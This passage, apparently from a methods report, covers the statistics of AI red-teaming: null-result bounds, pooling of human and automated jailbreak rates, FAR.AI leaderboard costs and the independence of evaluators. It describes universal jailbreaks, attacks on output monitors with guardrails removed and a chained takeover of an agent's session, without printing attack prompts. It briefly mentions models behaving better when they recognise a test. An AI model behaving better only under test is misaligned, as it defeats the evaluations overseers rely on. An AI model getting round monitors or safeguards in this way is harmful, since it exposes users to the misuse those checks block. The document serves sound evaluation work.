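A bound applies only to attackers like the ones who took part. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a two-stage version of their classifiers. Participants in a bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. If those queries were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per query would be about one in 190,000. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. No statistical adjustment to the bounty's queries could have predicted this, because the experts were a different population of attackers.

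The same study shows that a few successes are weak evidence of a difference between systems. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability (an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions) in about 198,000 queries to the newest system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest. The rate was nearly three-quarters lower for the newest system, but if the two were equally hard to break and every query were independent, the newest would do at least this well about 15% of the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests.

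Kaur suggests a way to check whether a campaign's failure means anything. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A null result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

In one of Kaur's invented examples, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so failure cuts the odds to a ninth. If *q*₀ were 85%, failure would cut them only to two-thirds, because the campaign would succeed against nearly any system. To estimate *q*₁, the developer needs the same testers to attack a positive control, a system known to be breakable, under the same conditions. The library could ask its readers to try last year's chatbot first. If they can't break that one either, their failure to break the new one isn't reassuring.

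The decision to stop can bias the result in either direction. If a tester stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts, a true rate of 1% will produce an average reported rate of 4.7%, because a lucky early success gives a very high rate. A developer can also repeat a campaign until one finds no break. Even if each campaign had a 74% chance of finding a break, at least one in ten campaigns would find none 95% of the time. It is reasonable to test again after fixing the system, but readers need to know about every round to judge the last one.

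### GPT-5's 5,000 hours

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes the card as reporting more than 9,000 hours, so the published total seems to have changed. Within a day of the release, at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The security firm NeuralTrust said it had obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon with three messages, and Tenable, another security firm, said it had done so with four.

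The 5,000 hours of testing had already produced successful attacks, so it would be wrong to conclude that the testing missed what outsiders found in a day. In one campaign, 19 testers with biology doctorates reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or one every eight hours. OpenAI judged that three of the 46 contained specific information of practical use for developing biological weapons, and that its output monitor would have blocked those three. In another, participants on Gray Swan's platform submitted 277 successful jailbreaks in 28,367 attempts, or 0.98%. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to details that attackers wouldn't have, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was patching it.

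The claims after release also concerned a different harm. OpenAI built its strongest safeguards around biological weapons, and instructions for a simple incendiary weapon wouldn't test them. It's debatable whether such a result should count as a jailbreak, and people disagreed about similar questions with Claude Fable 5. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release.

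The total of 5,000 hours is therefore a poor guide to what the testing could rule out. The hours were split across several kinds of harm and average about 12 per person. The total is also small compared with the attention a popular model gets, since ten thousand curious users could match it by spending half an hour each.

OpenAI's evidence that attackers were failing is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI sorted Gray Swan's 277 jailbreaks into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. If the 58 are treated as independent, the upper bound on the share that would get through is 5%. The bound rises to 39% when the six groups are treated as the units, and this figure is more relevant to whether the monitor would block a new kind of attack.

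### Huge totals and narrow intervals

Automated adversarial tests often produce so many attempts that random error almost vanishes, but any bias in the judging stays the same size. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. When the researchers read the responses, they found that most were refusals that had triggered the scoring rule by quoting the harmful phrase. They estimate that the typical default scoring rule has a true positive rate of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 30%.

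Suppose a test with that scoring rule makes 100,000 independent attempts, of which 1% truly succeed. The reported success rate will be about 31%, with a 95% interval about 0.6 percentage points wide, but only about 3% of the reported successes will be real. Another million attempts would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Franco's study of Claude models, described earlier, shows the same problem on a real test. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that the study involved hundreds of thousands of attempts. The original panel of three judges confirmed 1,620 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8. If these were independent, random error would be about 5% either way, but the count fell by 19% when Franco later switched to a stricter panel of five judges.

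*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an automated study of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson score intervals, which work well for percentages near zero. Three people also checked some of the judge's labels. With a large sample, checking labels matters more than the choice of interval. The study treats its prompts as independent, so its intervals would be too narrow if many prompts shared a template.

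### What should accompany a null result

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers state the claim they are testing and match the attack to the adversary in that claim. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, in which experts found a universal jailbreak and built a custom program to apply it across long tasks. A test limited to simple prompting could have supported only a claim about simple prompting. Combining this advice with Kaur's reporting template, a null result should come with:

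- the exact failure that testers looked for, and who or what judged it
- the number of independent testers or runs, as well as the attempts and hours each contributed
- an upper bound in a stated unit, with any adjustment for clustering
- the testers' experience, tools and access, and their results on a positive control
- the stopping rule, fixed in advance, and the results of any earlier rounds

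For the library, this might read: "Ten experienced testers each worked alone for a day, and none found a wording that makes the chatbot reveal the ending of most novels. A similar tester could still have up to a 26% chance of finding one in a day. Seven of the ten found one for last year's chatbot under the same conditions."

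## Can human and automated results be pooled?

Suppose the library tests its chatbot twice, once with readers typing messages by hand and once with a program, and wants a single figure for its annual report. It could pool the results by dividing the number of successful attacks in both tests by the total number of attempts. But that figure can depend more on how many messages were sent in each test than on how well the chatbot resisted them.

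### Where the weights come from

Let *h* be the success rate of human attempts, *a* the success rate of automated attempts, and *w* the human share of all attempts. Then

pooled rate = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *a*

If people succeed in 40 of 2,000 attempts (2%) and a program succeeds in 300 of 100,000 (0.3%), the pooled rate is 340 out of 102,000, or 0.33%. This is close to the program's rate because people made only about 2% of the attempts. Doubling the human success rate to 4% would raise the pooled rate only to 0.37%.

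The program's result gets 98% of the weight because programs send messages quickly, not because anyone chose that weighting. In the security puzzles that Mulla and colleagues studied, pooling by attempts would give an average automated session as much weight as 59 manual ones, even though people thought more carefully about the outcome of each attempt.

An attempt doesn't represent the same amount of effort for a person and a program either. Nasr and colleagues point out that a program may need orders of magnitude more attempts to find its first break and still take less time than a person. Stopping rules can differ too. A program that moves on after its first success records at most one success per scenario, while skilled participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition recorded more by shortening attacks that already worked.

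Pooling also makes the result look more precise. If every attempt is independent, the 95% interval is about ±0.04 percentage points around the pooled rate of 0.33%, compared with ±0.6 points around the human rate of 2%. The extra precision comes from the program's 100,000 attempts, which add no information about what people can do.

### When the safer system looks worse

Pooling can even reverse a comparison between two systems. In this invented example, attackers succeed less often against system B in both tests:

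| | Human attempts | Automated attempts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
| System B | 72 of 900 (8%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

System B's pooled rate is nearly four times as high as system A's. People succeed more often than the program against either system, and most attempts against B were human, while most against A were automated. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, disappears if both systems face the same mix. With A's mix of 10% human attempts, B's rate would be 0.8%, compared with A's 1.9%. With B's mix of 90% human attempts, A's rate would be 9.1%, compared with B's 7.2%.

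The samples are small enough that chance could explain B's lead in either test, but chance doesn't cause the reversal. Multiplying every count by a thousand would leave the percentages, and therefore the reversal, unchanged.

A developer could produce this pattern unintentionally. If it tested last year's model mostly with automated attempts and then hired a large team of human testers for this year's, the pooled rate could rise even though the new model was safer. A developer could also lower the pooled rate on purpose. If B's developer ran another 9,000 automated attempts and they all failed, the pooled rate would fall from 7.2% to 0.72% with no change to the system.

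A change in attackers can also distort the results of a single human test. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model behind PromptGuard, a filter that looks for prompt injections. The rates for Grok 4 and Command A Reasoning also rose. The filter shouldn't make attacks more likely to work, so the challenges with and without it probably attracted different participants, or the same participants at different stages of practice.

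### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that tests an expert's attacks and randomly assembled ones against the same models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program randomly combined these into 1,000 variants, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. Each variant is a fixed attack that can be applied to any harmful request.

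Timm and colleagues ran all 1,500 variants against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Random variants | Expert-guided variants | Pooled | Reported cost per universal jailbreak (random search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
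| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 448 of 1,500 (29.9%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 249 of 1,500 (16.6%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 1,500 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 1,500 | over $14,200, if one exists |

The percentages are shares of variants rather than attempts. Each variant was first tested on eight requests per domain, and only variants that worked on at least half of those requests went on to further rounds, the last of which used the full set of 72. Successful variants were therefore tested far more often than unsuccessful ones, so a rate per attempt would give them extra weight.

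The apparent size of the expert's advantage also depends on the denominators. Timm and colleagues write that expert guidance found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The counts are 6 times as high for Grok and 13 times as high for Gemini. But the expert's pool had half as many variants, so the share that worked was 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini.

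Pooling wouldn't reverse the ranking here, because every model was tested on the same two sets of variants. However, the pooled percentages mean very little, because they depend on the decision to run two random variants for every expert one. With 10,000 random variants and the same underlying rates, Grok's pooled figure would fall from 29.9% to 9.7% and Gemini's from 16.6% to 3.9%.

It is better to report human and automated results separately even when neither set contains a success. Pooling them gives no successes in 1,500 variants and a 95% upper bound of about 0.2% on the success rate, but that bound applies to a mixture that is two-thirds random variants. The bound is 0.6% for variants like the expert's, which were far more effective against the other two models.

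A total would also hide information in the separate results. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains. Across Grok 4.5 and Gemini, the expert's variants and random variants succeeded most in nearly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones.

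The same program sent both sets of attacks, and the red-teamer chose combinations from experience without adapting them to the targets' replies, so neither set amounts to a human red-team campaign. The comparison isolates one human contribution, the choice of what to combine, and relies on one person's choices. The published intervals treat the 500 expert variants as independent, so they don't reflect how much another expert's results might differ.

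In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says more broadly that he thinks people are still better at recognising an attack pattern that will generalise than hill-climbing search, which repeatedly improves on its best result so far. He may be right, but the leaderboard can't show this because its random search doesn't learn from its results, and Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target.

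### When pooling is defensible

Two results can be pooled when they estimate the same quantity, the estimand discussed earlier. For two attack tests, that means matching:

- *The system configuration*, including its filters and reasoning setting. FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning but Grok and Gemini at high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to break, so this can't explain why Claude and GPT did better, but it would matter in a closer contest.
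- *The scenarios*, or at least the population from which testers drew them.
- *The success criterion and the judge.* Kaur mentions XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that measures whether a model refuses too much. A failure on XSTest is a refusal, so adding it to a count of harmful answers would make no sense.
- *The counting unit*, along with the rule for when an attacker stops.
- *The attacker's access*, such as whether the attacker can see the system's intermediate steps.
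- *The budget.* OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

A human campaign and an automated test rarely meet all of these conditions, though two groups of testers with the same instructions and hours could, as could two runs of the same program with different random seeds.

Even if they do, the number of attempts is a poor choice of weights when the two rates differ. The weights should match a stated threat. Suppose a developer finds that people typing by hand make 10% of the attacks on its service and programs make the other 90%. With the earlier rates of 2% and 0.3%, the weighted rate is

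0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.47%

This is an estimate of how often an attack on that service succeeds, and it doesn't change when the developer runs the program for another night. If people made half the attacks, the estimate would be 1.15%.

The right weights are seldom known. Kaur writes that no large public collection of real adversarial traffic seems to exist. A developer can study its own logs, but attacks it failed to notice will be missing. Attackers can also change their behaviour, so a weighted average that fits last year's traffic may be wrong as soon as someone publishes a good attack program.

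### The case for one headline number

Most people who use safety results can't work through a dozen tables. A buyer comparing four models or an official setting a minimum standard needs a short summary. A developer that publishes many results can also advertise whichever is most flattering. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a related argument for a shared measure: developers usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure or how it compares with competitors.

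I find nothing in this argument that requires pooling, and FAR.AI's own headline figures don't use it.

FAR.AI's costs of $58 and $278 come from random search alone, and it reports the expert's results separately. Readers get one number for each model and can find out which kind of attack it describes. But that number reflects a fairly weak attacker, and FAR.AI acknowledges that this makes its headline costs optimistic.

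A report can also give a headline figure alongside the separate results behind it. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a system performs when it faces publicly known jailbreaks. Its jailbreak benchmark gives this "resilience gap" both overall and for each type of hazard, so a reader who disagrees with how MLCommons combines the hazards can look at them individually.

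A pooled rate published without its parts can't be corrected later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with attack success rates are often impossible to fix afterwards unless researchers kept very detailed records. A pooled report needs at least the number of successes and the total for each test, which fit on one line.

### What published guidance covers

None of the official documents discussed here gives a rule for merging human and automated attack results, though several address related questions. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, produced *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. It covers automated evaluations but excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. Some of its advice still applies, including its recommendations to score all outputs by the same criteria,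 even when evaluators tailor the prompts to each model, and to measure the components of a broad concept separately. It also describes automated evaluations as a complement to manual ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Another NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers the analysis of benchmark results. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing systems. This would rule out most pooling of human and automated results, though OpenAI doesn't discuss pooling directly.

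Medicine has a longer tradition of combining studies, known as meta-analysis. Researchers normally compare the treatments within each trial and then average the differences, because adding up patients across trials can produce the reversal described above. System B's rate is two points lower than A's in the human test and one point lower in the automated test, so any weighted average of these differences correctly favours B.

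However, meta-analysis doesn't settle how to combine a human success rate with an automated one for a single system. Its usual methods give more weight to more precise results, which would again favour the program with 100,000 attempts. Some methods allow the true rates to vary between studies, but one human campaign and one automated test are too few to estimate that variation.

### Taking the worst result

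If an attacker can choose between working by hand and running a program, the higher success rate is more relevant than the average. In the opening example, a developer would report 2% and state that it came from human testers. Adding thousands of weak automated attempts doesn't lower this figure. Reporting it also helps avoid the kind of mistake a developer would have made by testing CYGNET only with programs.

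The human and automated success rates still have to use the same unit. A program that breaks 69% of scenarios isn't necessarily more dangerous than people who succeed in 10% of their submissions, because their successful submissions might together break every scenario.

Picking the highest of many results also exaggerates the risk. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of 100 attempts each, and the true success rate in every test is 2%. The highest measured rate will average a little over 4% by chance alone. Repeating that test with new attempts would give a fairer figure.

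### Counting scenarios broken by either method

A developer that wants to fix its system needs to know which scenarios anyone broke, whatever the method. Suppose that people and a program attack the same 37 scenarios. People break 13, the program breaks 20, and 9 of these are the same:

| | Program succeeded | Program failed |
|---|---|---|
| People succeeded | 9 | 4 |
| People failed | 11 | 13 |

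People, the program, or both broke 24 of the 37 scenarios (13 + 20 − 9), or 65%. Pooling would count each scenario twice and give 33 out of 74, or 45%, which understates the share of scenarios that are vulnerable. The developer would have missed four vulnerable scenarios without human testing and eleven without the program.

Participants broke all 29 of Nasr and colleagues' shared scenarios, so adding the program's 20 successes leaves the combined coverage at 100%. The program might still be the better tool for testing the next model, since a developer can rerun it without recruiting hundreds of people.

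Combined coverage, like any scenario coverage, can rise but never fall as testing effort increases, so comparisons between models need the same tests with the same budgets.

### Estimating what both methods missed

Neither attack broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, but some of these may still be breakable. Capture–recapture is an obvious method to try for estimating how many security flaws both attacks missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks.

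In the example, people broke 9 of the 20 scenarios that the program broke, or 45%. If people also broke 45% of all breakable scenarios, then their 13 successes imply a total of

13 × 20 / 9 ≈ 29

The two methods together found 24, so about five of the remaining 13 would be breakable. But this estimate depends on assumptions that attack tests are likely to violate.

The method assumes that people's chance of breaking a scenario is unrelated to the program's chance of breaking it. In practice, some scenarios are easy for both. Suppose all 37 scenarios are breakable and 10 are easy. People break 8 of the easy scenarios and the program breaks 9, with an overlap of about 7. Of the 27 hard ones, people break 5 and the program breaks 11, with an overlap of about 2. The totals are again 13 and 20, with an overlap of about 9. The formula would still give about 29, although the true number is 37.

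The estimate would instead be too high if people were good at one kind of scenario and the program at another, because their results would overlap less. Passing attacks from one test to the other would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

Unlike the number of fish in a lake, the number of breakable scenarios depends on the attempt budget, because a scenario that survives 800 attempts might break on the 5,000th. The example is also too small to support a firm estimate. Even if the methods were independent and all 37 scenarios were equally breakable, an overlap of nine or more would occur about 15% of the time. The estimate of 29 is at best a reminder that the list of 24 scenarios, which is a finding, is probably incomplete.

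### Putting a price on success

One way to compare human and automated attempts is by cost per success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. Suppose the 2,000 human attempts in the opening example cost $6,000 in paid time and the program's 100,000 attempts cost $1,000 in computing. The 40 human successes would then cost $150 each, and the program's 300 would cost $3.33 each. People succeeded nearly seven times as often per attempt, but each of their successes would cost 45 times as much.

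OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it, because a low success rate may still matter if the attacker can afford to keep trying. As with success rates, averaging the human and automated costs would be unhelpful, because an attacker who can use either method will choose the cheaper one.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak depends on the method of calculation. Timm and colleagues got $58 for Grok 4.5 by dividing what they had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They also modelled an attacker who needs only one, and who tries each variant on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. The cost under this model is higher when many of the successful variants are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder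 to find by chance than ten different ideas.

For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the simple average is $24 and the modelled cost is $206, or $954 without the quick screening step. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, but in the model it is the most expensive of the four domains where random search found anything. Chemical is the cheapest of the four, at $102. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

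The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound on the expected cost, which Timm and colleagues calculated with the rule of three because they had no successes to count. The same figure appears for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing, so the bound depends on how much they searched and doesn't measure how strong a model's safeguards are. Because the bound is on an average, a lucky attacker could pay much less.

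FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares this modelled minimum of $14,200 with the simple average of $58 for Grok. Using modelled costs for Grok as well gives a gap of about 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the domain. That is still very large, and the true gap could be larger because the $14,200 is only a lower bound.

These costs leave out the expert's time and years of experience, which Timm and colleagues don't price but which would be most of the expense. At a success rate of 77%, someone using the expert's variants against Grok would need to try only 1.3 on average, so the computing would cost very little.

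### Putting the method into a model

A hierarchical model can analyse human and automated results together without merging them. It treats each attempt as the result of several influences:

log-odds of success = baseline + method + scenario + attacker

The log-odds is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Using it lets the model add the terms together without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The method term is the difference between human and automated attacks. The scenario and attacker terms account for differences in scenario difficulty and attacker skill. The model estimates how much these terms vary, and pulls the estimate for a scenario with few attempts towards the average for all scenarios.

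Feffer and colleagues used a model of this kind in their experiment on red-teaming instructions. They estimated the effect of four properties of the instructions, such as whether they included examples, from the 20,812 attacks that gave usable results. They allowed success rates to vary by type of risk, original template and target model, so that differences between targets wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the instructions. This also let them compare how much the instructions and the target each mattered.

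Government institutes recommend similar models for other evaluations. Keller and colleagues show that these models can estimate the difficulty of each benchmark question and where the variation in results comes from. NIST's *New Report* presents this work as a way to make benchmark evaluations more statistically valid. The UK's AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a framework for results with several layers, such as repeated answers to questions within topics. The institute warns that conventional analysis can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities because it doesn't track uncertainty at each layer.

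The method term reliably estimates the difference between human and automated attacks only if the tests are well designed. If people and programs attack different scenarios, the model can't separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the scenarios. If experts judge the human attacks and a language model judges the automated ones, the method term will include the difference between the judges. Testing with only one program can't show how other programs would perform, no matter how many attempts it makes. The model needs an extra term if one system is weaker against people and another is weaker against programs, because no single difference between the methods applies to both systems.

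A hierarchical model can predict success rates for people and for programs on the same scenarios, but anyone who wants one overall rate must still choose how much weight to give each.

### Combining evidence instead of rates

Human and automated results can both help answer whether a model is safe enough, even if they are measured in different units. Kaur measures a test by how much its result changes the odds that a model is unsafe. In Kaur's invented examples, a clean run of 520 benchmark prompts multiplies those odds by 0.77, while an unsuccessful campaign by skilled testers multiplies them by one-ninth. If the two results are independent, both factors apply, and the odds fall to about a twelfth of their original value.

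This calculation gives the campaign most of the weight, even though the campaign is one trial and the benchmark is 520. A benchmark like Kaur's would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the campaign. The calculation weights tests by how well they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, whereas pooling by attempts would weight them by size.

The two tests' results can be combined only if both tests use the same definition of "unsafe". Kaur's two examples use different definitions, so the combined figure only illustrates the arithmetic. Kaur leaves open how to combine different sources of evidence in practice, and warns that they may have a common cause. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, it may pass both tests for that reason, and multiplying their effects would overstate the evidence.

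## How independent are the testers?

Multiplying the evidence from two tests, as in Kaur's calculation, works only if the tests are independent of each other. When developers call a tester "independent", they usually mean instead that the tester has no ties to the company. A test can have one kind of independence without the other. The library's staff could attack their own chatbot with questions that nobody had tried before. An outside auditor could replay the fifty messages that the staff had already used to fix the chatbot, in which case the auditor's test wouldn't be independent of the staff's.

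### Ties to the developer

A developer can influence a test by paying for it, choosing what it covers, granting access, judging the results or controlling what the tester publishes. These are typical arrangements, though contracts vary:

| Tester | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who grants access? | Who judges? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
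| Contracted tester | Developer | Both, by agreement | Developer | Tester, then often the developer | Developer, or the tester after a review |
| Bug bounty | Developer, for accepted reports | Developer | Developer | Developer | Participants, if the rules allow it |
| Public competition | Organiser and sponsors, often including developers | Organiser, often with sponsors | Developers, or nobody if the model is public | Organiser | Organiser |
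| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute, within what the developer agrees to | Developer, usually voluntarily | Institute, often with the developer's checks | Institute or developer, often after a review |
| Self-funded evaluator | Its own income or donors | Evaluator | Nobody, if the model is public | Evaluator | Evaluator |

Self-funded evaluators have the most freedom, but they must still use the model on the developer's terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it.

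Testers described as "third-party" may or may not have chosen their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that developers give to outsiders. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them. In robustness work, they apply their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, they add expertise or labor to the developer's testing. A developer could describe all three as third-party testing in a system card, although someone hired to help an internal team may be following that team's plan.

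The Forum also accepts open-ended testing by internal staff if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. A separate internal team may well bring fresh ideas, but the developer still pays its members and decides what to publish.

### What developers say about their testers

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether independent organisations had tested their models before release. It defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes for its model o3 and named the US and UK government institutes and three private evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it had paid private consultants in some instances, but that payment never depended on their findings. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the company,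 but a paid consultant still has a financial tie and so doesn't meet the survey's definition.

OpenAI's other answers show how much control a developer can keep:

- *Time.* The longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks.
- *Volume.* Evaluators could send more requests than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still capped the number.
- *Publication.* Evaluators could publish freely about tests that they ran on the released model. Results from the testing period before release fell under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval.
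- *The system card.* OpenAI agreed excerpts with the evaluators and showed them its summaries, but had the final say over what went in.

The publication rule matters most when a test finds a serious problem before release, because that is the result OpenAI can review. But review doesn't always lead to suppression, as METR published its full report on GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing, and many developers disclose less.

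According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the external testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but Google DeepMind controlled most of the rest of the process. It paid the testers for their time and received their analyses and raw data, and its own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI, which released Grok 4, named individual testers, so readers couldn't look into the testers' other ties. The report also found no mention of external testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

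More recent agreements give some testers firmer rights. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments inside the company. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

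### Following the money

Evaluators that refuse developers' fees may still depend on donations from developers' staff. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies and, when it last updated the policy, had carried out no paid evaluations. It refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control.

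Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It doesn't accept pay that depends on the outcome, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

It isn't obvious whether fees or donations are better. A fee gives the evaluator a reason to keep the customer happy, while a donor whose savings are tied to a developer may lose money if the developer does badly in an evaluation. Readers can at least judge the size of the tie from Transluce's percentages. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the problems the field still has to solve.

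Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the paper's hypothetical case, an evaluator's sister runs the company under evaluation and offers him a job at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is unflattering.

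Disclosure rules could cover the job offer fairly easily. The hope of another invitation is harder to regulate, because the developer doesn't have to promise or threaten anything. That hope affects every evaluator that relies on special access, even those that take no money. These incentives aren't evidence that any particular evaluator softened a result.

### What deep access gives a tester

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes some of the deepest access a developer had given outside red teams up to then. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, the internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. The institute could also read the reasoning of the monitors, which are models that check conversations for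 danger. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including its account bans.

This helps because safeguards work in layers. If a model refuses a request, the tester never learns whether the monitor behind it would have caught a harmful answer. With the refusals removed, the tester can attack the monitor directly. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

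CAISI, the US institute, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. CAISI's experts combined them with an attack on the agent itself. The complete attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the system was built, so the result supports giving testers time and information.

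The same access can make a result harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning or switch off account bans. By the end of the intensive testing period, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have led OpenAI to ban a real attacker. A success under these conditions therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often real attackers would find it.

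Close cooperation also ties the tester to the developer. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can offer less next time. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations in response to what the institute found. By the end, UK AISI was assessing safeguards that it had helped to improve. According to OpenAI, the institute considered them substantially stronger. They probably were, since OpenAI was fixing real faults, but confirmation from a team that hadn't taken part would be more convincing.

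UK AISI writes that outside evaluations are legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. A government institute is freer of such conflicts than a contractor because the developer doesn't pay its staff, but it still needs the developer's permission to access a model before release. UK AISI also thinks the science is too new for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

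### When access terms change what a test measures

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, to protect trade secrets and security. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks its signatories to provide "adequate access", which can include the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Both positions are reasonable. A model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, but testing only the protected product can't show how the model behaves when its safeguards are removed.

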